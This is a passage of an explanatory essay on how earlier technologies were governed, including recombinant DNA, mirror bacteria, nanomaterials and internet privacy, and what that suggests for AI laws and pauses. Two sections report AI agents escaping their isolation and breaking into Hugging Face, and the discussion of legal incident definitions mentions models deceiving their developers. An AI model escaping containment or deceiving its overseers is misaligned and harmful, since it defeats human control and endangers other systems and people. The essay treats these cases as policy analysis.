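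Some scientists adapted their experiments to the safety rules. The team that first got bacteria to make human insulin, in 1978, built the genes chemically instead of taking them from human tissue, and so avoided the strictest containment requirements. Early in 1977, however, researchers in San Francisco cloned a rat insulin gene using a carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with an approved carrier, but the public learned of the original experiment only months later.

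The rules were loosened as evidence accumulated. In 1977, infectious-disease specialists meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that the standard laboratory strain was very unlikely to become a dangerous gut microbe. The NIH first relaxed its guidelines substantially at the end of 1978 and then revised them every few months. By 1995, after millions of experiments and no documented harm to public health, most of this work was unregulated in the United States, and some of it was being done in high-school classrooms.

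### What the organisers left out

The Asilomar organisers limited the meeting to the safety of the experiments, leaving out biological weapons, the ethics of altering human genes, and commercial use. In *The recombinant DNA controversy*, Berg and Singer (1995) describe leaving out ethical and legal questions as a "deliberate" choice, made partly because time was short and partly because the applications seemed remote. Berg later wrote that scientists had expected to deal with the other issues as they became imminent.

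Biological weapons and commercial interests were closer to the Asilomar conference than they appeared. In *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (2025), Matthew Cobb, a historian of genetic engineering (no connection with the 2008 forum's Michael Cobb), points out that the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret biological weapons programme and that members of its Asilomar delegation were involved. A few weeks before the conference, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California had quietly applied for a patent on a basic splicing technique. Cobb argues that if reporters had known, the scientists' offer to regulate themselves would have looked like a way of getting rich. The universities eventually earned about $250 million from their patents.

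Susan Wright, who wrote a history of the regulations, takes a harsher view in an email quoted in *spineless again*, by the campaign group Biosafety Now. She says the NIH had already decided on voluntary controls and the conference existed to support that decision, so Berg and his colleagues had to exclude the larger questions. It is hard to tell their motives from the outcome. The narrow agenda certainly helped them, because biologists could agree in four days on how to filter a laboratory's air but were very unlikely to agree on who should own genes.

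A session on weapons is unlikely to have stopped the Soviet programme, whose members had strong reasons to keep it secret. The critics have a better case on commerce. In early 1975 almost no company had money at stake in gene splicing, which in Collingridge's terms made it the easiest time to set conditions. When companies later took it up, the NIH had no authority over those it did not fund.

### The case against self-policing

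Some biologists objected at the time. On the third day of the conference, members of Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, circulated an open letter. They did not believe that molecular biologists could regulate the field wisely by themselves, and wanted to extend the pause until the public had a say. The conference participants never formally discussed the letter.

Residents helped set the rules in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT. Mayor Alfred Vellucci held a hearing on gene splicing in the city the evening the NIH released its guidelines. Cambridge then created a review board of residents. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that the board had to produce rules the city council would accept, or the council would ban the research. The board met twice a week through the autumn, questioned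 scientists about their plans and held debates between supporters and opponents. In February 1977 the council passed an ordinance that allowed the research but went beyond the federal rules by adding a city biohazards committee and regular inspections. Several other university towns, including Ann Arbor and Princeton, worked out their own rules.

The Cambridge board resembled the citizens' panels of the 2008 technology forum, except that the council would vote on its proposals. Issues in Science and Technology presents the episode as evidence that self-policing by experts is never enough, and credits the public process with building the trust that helped Cambridge become a centre of biotechnology. The city also had two of the world's leading research universities, so the industry might have grown there anyway. But the ordinance did not drive the industry away, although many scientists had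 feared it would.

Sheldon Krimsky, a policy scholar who sat on the Cambridge board, criticised how the Asilomar organisers chose participants, reached decisions and handled dissent. He thought they should have sought nominations from specialists in infectious disease and approached groups concerned with the environment and workers' health. He conceded that the organisers might then have lost control of the issues. More outsiders would not necessarily have meant stricter rules. Experts on gut infections were among those who thought the danger exaggerated, and with more of them at Asilomar, the scientists might have reached the Falmouth conclusion two years sooner.

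Berg and Singer reply that the first rules were provisional. Strict containment let the research go on while scientists found out how the altered organisms behaved, and officials could relax it without a new law. Congress considered legislation but was too divided to enact any, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. A law written in 1977 might have stayed in force after the evidence no longer supported it.

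This is a good argument for rules over a continued ban. Fredrickson points out that the experiments scientists feared most could have shown whether the fear was justified. Containment let scientists learn by doing on a small scale, which a complete ban would have prevented. The argument is weaker for leaving scientists in charge. All the important evidence pointed towards loosening the rules, which most of them wanted, so nobody found out whether they would have tightened the rules as readily if the bacteria had proved dangerous.

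### The 2025 reunion and mirror bacteria

Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that Asilomar's legacy is its approach to self-regulation more than any particular rule. In February 2025 about 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar to discuss that legacy. The organisers invited social scientists, activists, artists and members of Indigenous groups, and put weapons, ownership and AI on the programme.

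Cobb, who took part, reports that the participants soon gave up on reaching a single conclusion. They published 27 statements, each supported by at least a tenth of them, and called these "entreaties" so that people could sign without agreeing to every word. The 1975 meeting had produced a decision, but its organisers had excluded the hard questions, most of which their successors allowed. Even so, the later participants barely discussed experiments that make viruses more dangerous or the genetic modification of human embryos.

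The appeal closest in spirit to the original concerned mirror bacteria. Many of life's molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and living things use only one form of each. All natural proteins, for example, are made from left-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect a mirror bacterium, and the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it. If it found enough nutrients that don't come in left- and right-handed forms, it might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

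In December 2024, 38 scientists warned of this in *Science*. They thought nobody could build such an organism for at least a decade, and recommended that nobody try unless there was compelling evidence that it would be safe. They asked funders to state publicly that they would not fund the work. They did not object to making individual mirror molecules, which could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Kate Adamala, one of the lead authors, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped.

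A pause on mirror bacteria should be easier to keep than the 1974 pause. No laboratory can make them yet, no product depends on them, and the work would need years of grants, which funders can refuse with little loss to themselves. Unlike the 1974 pause, this one would have no end date, since the scientists are asking for something close to a permanent ban. It is also harder to decide which research to stop. A mirror version of the ribosome, which assembles proteins, could help chemists develop better drugs, but building one would also be a large step towards a mirror cell.

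The early official response was advisory. In 2025 UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. The recommendation gives funders a reason to reject applications, but it does not bind private laboratories or governments that want a weapon.

### Asking AI companies to pause

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with extreme risks, held a conference on AI at Asilomar, where biologists had met in 1975 to agree safety rules for recombinant DNA research. The conference produced 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of the participants. Under the principles, for example, developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety and should put strict controls on systems that can improve themselves. Thousands of researchers signed the principles, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI,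 and California's legislature endorsed them the next year.

The 2017 Asilomar AI principles cover much that the biologists' 1975 guidelines on recombinant DNA left out, including weapons, privacy and the sharing of wealth. But the 1975 guidelines specified which experiments needed an airlock. The AI principles contain no rules that specific, so two companies racing each other could both claim to be following them.

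In a far more specific open letter in March 2023, the institute asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It wanted developers and outside experts to use the time to write shared safety rules. If the companies would not stop, it wanted governments to make them. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

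No leading developer announced a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5, but that the letter lacked technical detail. In July Musk announced his own AI company. The letter brought the idea of a pause to a wide audience, and Britain held its AI Safety Summit that November. But ChatGPT's popularity had already made AI a political subject, so it is hard to say how much the letter added.

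Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, compares such calls to earlier calls to suspend genetic experiments. He suggests that the way genetic engineering is governed may suit AI that is easy to obtain and potentially very dangerous. But the conditions that made the DNA pause work are mostly missing for AI.

| | Gene splicing, 1974 | Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Most capable AI, 2023 to 2026 |
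|---|---|---|---|
| Who could do the work | A small group of laboratories | Nobody yet | A few companies, with others months behind |
| Who paid | Mainly public funders, led by the NIH | Research funders | Investors and customers |
| End point | A conference within months | None unless evidence of safety emerges | Six months proposed in 2023, none agreed since |
| Cost of stopping | Delayed papers | Abandoned plans | Lost sales, investment and market position |
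| How others would notice a breach | Publications and colleagues | Grants and publications | Mainly when a company releases a model |

Only a few companies lead the field, which makes a pause easier to arrange. But the best Chinese models, which anyone can download, are only some months behind, so companies that paused without the Chinese developers would soon lose their lead. No single funder can make all the companies wait. In 2004, Berg doubted that the Asilomar model would work where economic self-interest was strong, and few industries have more money at stake than AI.

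Containment has carried over to AI better. In 2023 Anthropic adopted "AI Safety Levels", loosely modelled on biosafety levels, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. But AI has no equivalent of Brenner's weakened bacteria. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposedly isolated, but they got round the barriers, and nothing in their design made them stop working outside.

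### The slowdown dispute of 2026

By 2026 some AI company leaders were talking about slowing down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the US government for a narrow waiver from antitrust law so that competitors could discuss safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work did not have to wait for a waiver.

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had in effect agreed to an AI slowdown by publicly supporting one (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026).

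American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back what they sell, because customers may end up paying the same for less. A company may slow down on its own, and its chief executive may say that everyone should do the same. The subscribers therefore need to show an agreement, and public statements alone are weak evidence of one. If they do, the companies' good intentions may not be a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

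The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about an exemption in *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026). Most respondents opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could help with the easier cases. Two companies that warn each other about a dangerous behaviour in their models are not obviously restricting competition. An agreement on when to train their next models, such as a pause like the one proposed in 2023, probably would restrict it.

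The companies can still act separately. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026), Axios reported that many employees no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. This would reduce some risks to the public, but Anthropic pointed out that it would not make the models safe. Keeping models internal would also make a pause harder for outsiders to check, because a company could stop releasing models but continue training them.

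The biologists of 1975 had to trust one another's promises for only seven months. The day after they voted, the NIH committee turned their agreement into conditions each laboratory had to meet to keep its grant. An AI company that slows down on its own has no comparable assurance that its competitors will also slow down.

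## From voluntary reporting to binding rules

A regulator of private companies usually can't enforce rules by withholding grants, as the NIH could with gene splicing, and the companies often know more than the regulator about a new product's risks. The regulator can ask them for this information, apply laws written for older products, or let the industry regulate itself until there is evidence of harm.

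### Asking companies what they know

In 2006 the British government had very little evidence on the risks of nanomaterials, so it could not tell how well its existing rules covered them. Its environment department, Defra, proposed a two-year scheme in which companies would voluntarily report what they knew. Some respondents to its consultation wanted reporting to be compulsory from the start. Defra (2006) replied that it did not have enough evidence to justify that. This was circular, because the reports were meant to supply the evidence. Campaign groups wanted to keep loose nanomaterials out of the environment until someone could assess the risks, and Defra rejected this too for lack of evidence.

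The form covered each material's properties, hazards and likely exposure, and companies could leave any field blank. To make it easy to take part, Defra promised to keep the data confidential, accepted forms prepared for other governments, asked for no new animal tests and set no minimum production level. Many respondents had warned, however, that companies were very unlikely to submit anything that might help a competitor.

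Defra's Voluntary Reporting Scheme opened in September 2006. By May 2008 it had received nine submissions, none of them in the latest quarter, according to *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme* (Bergeson, 2008). Defra was by then paying for a telephone survey to learn more about the companies. The scheme closed that September with 11 submissions, according to *Nano reporting goes mandatory* (2009), a blog post by the American environmental group EDF. Nine came from industry and two from universities. Fifteen companies and trade associations had commented on the proposal, which exceeded the number of industry submissions.

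The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began a similar programme in January 2008. In the basic part, companies would report what they already knew about each material, including how they used it and how they protected workers. In the in-depth part, they would help plan and pay for new tests. In its launch notice, *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program* (2008), EPA assumed 240 basic responses, each taking about 154 hours (roughly four working weeks), and 15 in-depth responses of 2,500 hours each.

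By December, 29 companies and trade associations had reported on 123 materials, and four companies had agreed to take part in testing. The EPA had asked for a separate form for each material, so 123 is probably the fairer number to compare with the 240 responses expected. If so, the basic part attracted about half the expected responses and the in-depth part about a quarter.

The agency's staff also compared the submissions with two public lists of nanomaterials and products. EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009) estimated that companies had not reported about 90% of the nanomaterials likely to be on sale. The estimate is rough, because the lists included foreign suppliers and products outside the programme, such as cosmetics. Very few submissions contained toxicity studies, which the agency needed to assess risk. The EPA called the programme a success so far,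 but conceded that most companies did not seem inclined to test their materials voluntarily.

Companies had little reason to take part, and those that stayed out avoided both the work and the scrutiny. Participants spent weeks on the form and received little more than a mention on a web page. The EPA refused to exempt them from later rules, and if a form showed that a company should already have notified the agency about a material, the company still had to comply. The agency found several such companies.

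The EPA had stronger powers over chemicals that counted as new. Since 2005 it had received more than 50 compulsory notices about new nanomaterials. Where necessary, it had required gloves and respirators, limited releases into the environment, or ordered tests.

Compulsory reporting eventually replaced both voluntary schemes. From 2013, France required companies that made, imported or distributed at least 100 grams of a nanomaterial a year to declare it. The maximum fine was only €3,000 plus €300 a day, but the government received thousands of declarations in the first year. Several companies in one supply chain might declare the same material, and many declarations covered long-established powders such as silica, so the French total cannot be compared directly with the 11 reports Britain received. In the United States, a compulsory rule took effect in August 2017, more than nine years after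 the voluntary programme began.

### Applying older laws

In June 1986 the Reagan administration published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which divided genetically engineered products among agencies that already regulated similar ones. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was responsible for foods and medicines, the Department of Agriculture for plants that might be pests, and the EPA for pesticides and some microbes. Its premise was that a product's characteristics matter more than the process used to make it, so no new biotechnology law was needed.

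This had advantages because these agencies could bind private companies, which the NIH guidelines had never done, and they already had inspectors and experience with similar products. Engineered crops were on American farms by the mid-1990s. In 2016 the National Academies found no substantiated evidence that foods from these crops were less safe than other foods.

However, the old laws fitted some products badly. The Department of Agriculture's powers came from laws against plant pests. Most early engineered crops fell under these laws because researchers had inserted the new genes using *Agrobacterium*, a microbe that infects plants. In 2011 the department decided that it could not regulate a lawn grass engineered to survive weedkiller, because its developer, Scotts, had not used a plant pest to make it. Using *Agrobacterium* would not have changed how likely the grass was to spread. Whether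 the department could regulate the grass therefore depended on how it was made, which the framework was supposed to prevent.

The FDA treated the added DNA in a fast-growing salmon as an animal drug. The salmon's developer began the approval process in 1995 and finished it in 2015.

Officials have tried to repair the framework, with mixed results. In 2020 the Department of Agriculture adopted rules based more on a plant's traits. A federal court struck them down in December 2024, and the department went back to the old ones.

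Existing law has similar strengths and gaps when regulators apply it to AI. Data protection law let Italy act quickly against ChatGPT, but it would have been much less useful if regulators had worried that the chatbot could help someone make a weapon.

### Leaving the internet to industry

The Clinton administration's policy on online business, *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce* (1997), began from the principle that the private sector should lead. In 1996, Congress had passed section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. The internet was changing quickly (Google was not yet a company), and the risk that detailed rules would soon be obsolete was a sensible reason for restraint.

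On privacy, the administration asked companies to write their own codes and said it would reconsider if that failed. In 1998 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, surveyed about 1,400 websites and found that more than 85% collected personal information, but only 14% gave any notice of what they did with it. By 2000 many more sites had privacy notices, but only 20% of a random sample even partly met all four of the commission's standards. The commission voted three to two to ask Congress for a law, but a new chairman dropped the request the following year.

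Congress passed a law on children's data in 1998, but 25 years after the commission's request it had still not passed a general federal privacy law. Meanwhile, companies had built an advertising industry on personal data, a clear case of the entrenchment that Collingridge described. Section 230 has also been hard to change, and Congress did not make its first major exception, for sex trafficking, until 2018.

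Light regulation probably helped American companies dominate much of the internet, although so did plentiful investment and a large home market. Self-regulation also gave the FTC a useful power to sue companies that break their published privacy policies, because doing so deceives customers. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken an earlier agreement on privacy. But a company can reduce the risk of being sued by promising less.

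### Where to draw the line

A binding rule has to specify what it covers. In 2011 the European Commission recommended defining a nanomaterial as a material in which at least half of the particles, by number, measure 1 to 100 nanometres in at least one dimension.

Suppose a powder contains 60 particles that are 50 nanometres wide for every 40 that are 500 nanometres wide. By number, 60% are small enough, so the powder counts as a nanomaterial. But a particle ten times as wide weighs 1,000 times as much, so the small particles make up only about 0.15% of the weight, and a definition by weight would have missed them. If the manufacturer adjusts the mixture so that only 49% of the particles are small, the powder no longer counts as a nanomaterial, although its hazards have hardly changed.

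There is no natural boundary at 100 nanometres. One respondent argued that unusual effects could occur even at 1,000. Defra had focused on materials with at least two dimensions of up to 200 nanometres, so the British scheme covered a sphere 150 nanometres wide, which the European definition excluded, but not a flake 50 nanometres thick and 1,000 wide, which the European definition included.

The EPA instead decided whether a chemical was new by its molecular identity, regardless of particle size. It therefore treated nanoscale silver as ordinary silver, an existing chemical, but classed carbon nanotubes as new because it considered them distinct from graphite.

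The European Commission had intended to review its definition of nanomaterials by December 2014 but did not publish a new one until June 2022. The new definition kept the 100-nanometre limit and the 50% share, but it covered only solid particles and dropped an option to use a lower share where there were concerns about health or the environment.

REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, has required specific data on nanomaterials since 2020, but only from companies that make or import at least a tonne of the substance a year. A company can make an enormous number of nanoparticles without reaching a tonne. A British royal commission had called this threshold REACH's most significant deficiency for nanomaterials long before 2020, as Taylor (2008) recounts in *UK report calls for nano regulations*. The commission found no evidence that nanomaterials had caused harm, but it wanted urgent action on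 testing and regulation.

AI laws use computing power in much the same way. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (a one followed by 25 zeros). California sets its threshold for a frontier model, its term for the most capable general-purpose models, ten times higher, at 10²⁶. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft in the House of Representatives by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, sets the same threshold as California.

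Developers can estimate computing power before they train a model, which makes it a convenient test, but it is a limited guide to what the model can do. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ in two years, which is below the American thresholds, and about 3.7 × 10²⁴ in four years, which is below the European one as well.

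In *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, Reuel and Undheim (2024) expect companies to experiment around the threshold and split products into several models that stay near it. They also criticise the EU's AI Act for having no provision to revise the threshold. That criticism appears to be mistaken, since Article 51 allows the Commission to change the threshold as the technology advances.

The American laws also use revenue thresholds, mainly to spare small companies. The House draft covers developers with more than $50 million in annual revenue and reserves its heaviest duties for those above $500 million. It counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so a large company could not avoid the rules by training its models in a small subsidiary. But a laboratory funded by investors and with no revenue would be exempt, however dangerous its model. California's law has no minimum revenue for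 its basic duties.

### What AI companies promised

Governments began with voluntary commitments for AI too. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House. They promised, for example, to test models before release and to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, many of them also White House signatories, promised to publish safety frameworks setting out what level of risk they considered intolerable and what they would do to stay below it.

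In 2025 Jennifer Wang, Rishi Bommasani and two colleagues scored the 16 companies that had made the White House commitments. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The researchers could score only what companies had disclosed, and companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail, so the true figure for weights is probably higher. On the Seoul promise, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025.

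This record is better than that of the nanomaterial schemes, probably because a few famous companies had made their promises in public, whereas a small nanotube manufacturer could ignore Defra without anyone noticing. But no one could fine an AI company for a low score, and a company could rewrite its framework when a promise became burdensome.

### What the new laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which had been their main voluntary commitment. Developers still choose most of the framework's contents, so one that writes a vague framework has less to comply with, as was the case for companies with vague privacy policies in the 1990s.

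New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU rules for models with systemic risk | House draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer publishes | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Safety framework | Summary of training data; technical details go to regulators | Safety framework and a report on each new model |
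| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | No, but the Commission can evaluate models | Twice a year for large developers |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation for each day it continues |

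The EU's duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. Its voluntary code of practice explains how to comply.

A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue that neglects one duty for 30 days could owe up to $1 million in California, $30 million under the House draft and $600 million in the EU. Actual fines may be much lower, and even the California maximum is only 0.005% of the company's revenue.

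The definition of an incident matters as much as the reporting deadline. Under California's law, the loss of control of a model generally counts only if it causes death or injury. A separate provision covers models that deceive their developer in ways that materially increase catastrophic risk. The House draft drops the requirement of death or injury. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolation and broke into Hugging Face. No one was reported hurt, so the draft would have covered the incident more clearly than California's law. The draft also counts any failure of a model's "risk-mitigation measures". Read literally, that could include every time a user tricks a chatbot into answering a forbidden question, and officials might receive more reports than they can handle.

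Illinois's similar law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028 (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). Audits address a weakness of the nanomaterial schemes, in which officials could not tell whether a company had reported everything.

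The House draft goes further by requiring audits every six months. Auditors would need a government licence and could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems. They would judge whether the developer's safeguards were adequate as well as whether it had followed its framework. But the developer would choose and pay its auditor, and the auditor would be immune from almost all lawsuits if a catastrophe followed. The draft also defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very profitable model could pass despite risks that would disqualify a less useful one.

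Another provision would keep confidential any information that companies share with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the course of its ordinary work, and would bar any government from using that information to regulate the activity it described. The EPA had offered nanomaterial companies no such protection. This protection might persuade AI developers to share more, but officials who learned of a danger this way would have to find other evidence before they could act on it.

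If Congress passed the draft, states could not enforce laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. They could still regulate how people sell and use those models. Courts would probably have to decide how much of the California, New York and Illinois laws survived.

### Rules that plan for their own revision

Adaptive regulation means writing rules that include a procedure for their own review and revision. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends it as the default for emerging technologies, because regulators start with little information and the technology keeps changing. Companies and the public also react to rules, by evading them or campaigning against them, so regulators should plan to cope with some harm as well as prevent it. The paper draws on Duke University law professor Jonathan Wiener's idea that regulation is itself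 a technology with benefits and side effects.

Wiener and the economist Lori Bennear distinguish two kinds of adaptation. In discretionary adaptation, officials review the evidence and decide whether to change the rule. In automatic adaptation, the rule specifies in advance how it will change, for example by tightening when pollution passes a certain level. Automatic changes are more predictable, but whoever writes the rule has to know beforehand what to measure, which is easier for a pollutant than for an AI model's ability to deceive its developer.

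The 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals is one of the best examples of successful revision. It originally required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs. The treaty provided for regular scientific assessments, and governments could tighten the limits on chemicals it already covered without negotiating a new treaty. In 1990 they agreed to end production of these CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 richer countries moved their deadline up to 1996. The chemical industry was developing substitutes, which helped.

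Air safety regulation also adapts well, partly because evidence comes from outside the regulator. The independent National Transportation Safety Board investigates American air accidents and recommends changes, and the Department of Transportation must reply within 90 days. None of the new AI laws creates a comparable body to investigate AI incidents.

A review date achieves less when nobody can enforce it. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to review its main air quality standards every five years. The agency has often been late, but campaigners can sue to make it act. Nobody could similarly force the European Commission to act, and it revised its definition of nanomaterials more than seven years late. It is hard to say how often adaptive regulation works, because these are individual cases and writers on the subject favour the successful ones.

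The usual objection to changing rules is that they create uncertainty for companies. A $30 million compliance system, for example, would cost a company $3 million a year if the rule lasted ten years, but $10 million a year if the rule changed after three and made the system useless. The company may therefore wait for the next version of the rule, or not invest at all. Reuel and Undheim accept that regulatory uncertainty is a drawback, along with regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over its regulator. Each review gives companies another chance to lobby, and the largest can afford to attend them all.

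This objection is weaker for AI developers than for, say, power companies, because developers replace their own models every few months. A regulator can also keep basic duties stable, such as reporting incidents, and revise only the thresholds and tests. It can announce when it will review them and what evidence would justify a change.

Under the House draft, officials would advise Congress every year, starting by January 2028, on updating the law's definitions. The main duties would expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them. Developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and hire auditors, so the full system might operate for only two years. If Congress failed to agree on a renewal, both the federal duties and the ban on state rules would lapse. California officials will also recommend updates to definitions every year, from 2027, but the state's law has no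 expiry date. If legislators cannot agree on updates, its duties will stay in force even if they are outdated.

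## Which lessons carry over to AI

In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested overseeing AI through an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. That year Mozilla published a joint statement arguing that openness and broad access would make AI safer, an approach close to how engineers developed the internet. A government could hardly apply both models to the same AI system, because inspectors cannot restrict something that anyone may download. It therefore needs a way to judge which comparison is sound.

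### How to reason from a precedent

Arguing from precedent takes four steps: choosing an earlier case, stating why it turned out as it did, checking that the same cause is present in AI, and looking for cases where the cause was present but the result differed.

Inspectors can limit the spread of nuclear weapons largely because every bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are scarce and hard to make. Anyone who proposes inspecting AI has to name an ingredient that developers would find just as hard to do without. The usual candidate is advanced computer chips. Nuclear technology and AI also both have military and civilian uses and take rare expertise, and some experts fear that either could end civilisation. Many arguments stop at such similarities, which do not show that inspectors could control AI.

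Cases that count against a lesson matter because a single success is weak evidence for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of new technologies meet a public backlash, and that consulting the public early either halves this to 10% or makes no difference. Someone who thinks these two possibilities are equally likely then learns of a technology that had early consultation and no backlash. This outcome had a 90% chance if consultation works and an 80% chance if it does not, so their confidence that it works should rise only from 50% to about 53%. If they then learn of a second technology that met a backlash despite early consultation, their confidence should fall to about 36%.

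Real cases are harder to use because nobody can rerun history with one thing changed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites researchers who make this point about their own work and add that the historical record may be biased.

### Did public engagement spare nanotechnology a backlash?

In the early 2000s many people in nanotechnology feared the kind of opposition that genetically modified (GM) crops had met in Europe. In 2004 two researchers at the British think tank Demos called for public debate earlier in the research process to prevent such opposition, as Pincock reported in *Avoiding a nanotech backlash*. In 2023 Andrew Maynard and Sean Dudley argued in The Conversation that this approach had worked. American officials had brought together scientists, companies, activists and others, and the resulting partnerships and technical standards had let nanotechnology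 thrive. They thought policymakers were ignoring this lesson with AI, since the White House mostly consulted company chiefs and the Senate mostly heard technical experts. Maynard had co-chaired the government's working group on nanotechnology's health and environmental effects, so he knew the work at first hand but was also judging efforts he had helped to lead.

A simpler explanation for the public's calm is that many people never noticed nanotechnology. *Current research on public perceptions of nanotechnology* reports that in annual American surveys from 2006 to 2009, between 37% and 49% of people had heard nothing at all about it. The national forum of 2008 cannot have calmed the whole country, because only 74 people completed it.

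Nanotechnology's effects may also have been milder, or at least harder to prove. In 2006, people in Germany reported breathing problems after using a cleaning spray called Magic Nano, which may not have contained any nanoparticles. But mild effects do not guarantee public acceptance. GM foods, for example, met fierce opposition despite their good safety record.

Susanna Priest, who studies how people perceive risk, suggested in The Scientist (2012) that people reacted differently to biotechnology and nanotechnology for cultural reasons. She argued that altering DNA offends many people's ideas of how the world ought to be, while altering ordinary materials does not. She had followed 76 South Carolina residents for 32 months, and about two-thirds viewed nanotechnology favourably throughout. They knew its risks were uncertain but were not especially frightened. A panel this small, from one state,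 cannot establish why Americans stayed calm, but her explanation does account for the different reactions to two technologies with uncertain risks.

The products were also easy to overlook, since people can't see the nanoparticles in a sunscreen. In a 2020 survey by the EU's chemicals agency, cited in *Regulatory assessment of nano-enabled health products in public health interest*, 62% of people considered a product less safe if they knew it contained nanomaterials. The public may therefore have stayed calm partly because people didn't know which products contained them.

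France does not fit easily with Maynard and Dudley's claim. *From Nano Backlash to Public Indifference* (Bensaude-Vincent, 2021) describes how public bodies spent €193 million on Minatec, a nanotechnology centre in Grenoble, with no public debate before the main decisions. Local activists opposed the project from 2004. In October 2009 a national commission began a series of 17 public meetings, but protesters disrupted so many that it had to cancel those in five cities. Before the series ended, Chemistry World reported that organisers had shut the public out of four meetings and held nine others successfully.

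Defenders of public engagement can reply that the commission came too late. Bensaude-Vincent, who led a civic group that organised debates on nanotechnology, largely agrees, and the group's six debates in Grenoble in 2006 were fairly peaceful. Defenders would find it harder to explain why France ended up about as calm as the United States even though France's national debate had failed. The French public lost interest during the 2010s, as nanotechnology was absorbed into ordinary products and into research programmes with other names.

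The British dispute over GM crops gives the claim some support. In *From Bio to Nano*, Kearnes, Grove-White and colleagues interviewed people who had helped to regulate the crops. An official committee assessed each crop's risks to health and the environment, but many people objected to corporate control of food or thought the crops unnatural. These concerns fell outside the committee's remit and came to be expressed as arguments about safety. Ignoring the public can therefore make a dispute worse, but it does not always cause one. Phone makers hardly consulted anyone before selling smartphones, and customers queued to buy them. Kearnes and colleagues also thought that directly comparing GM crops with nanotechnology was probably of limited value.

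The claim that engagement prevented an American backlash is therefore weak. More plausibly, talking to a wide range of people helped officials and companies find practical problems early and agree on standards.

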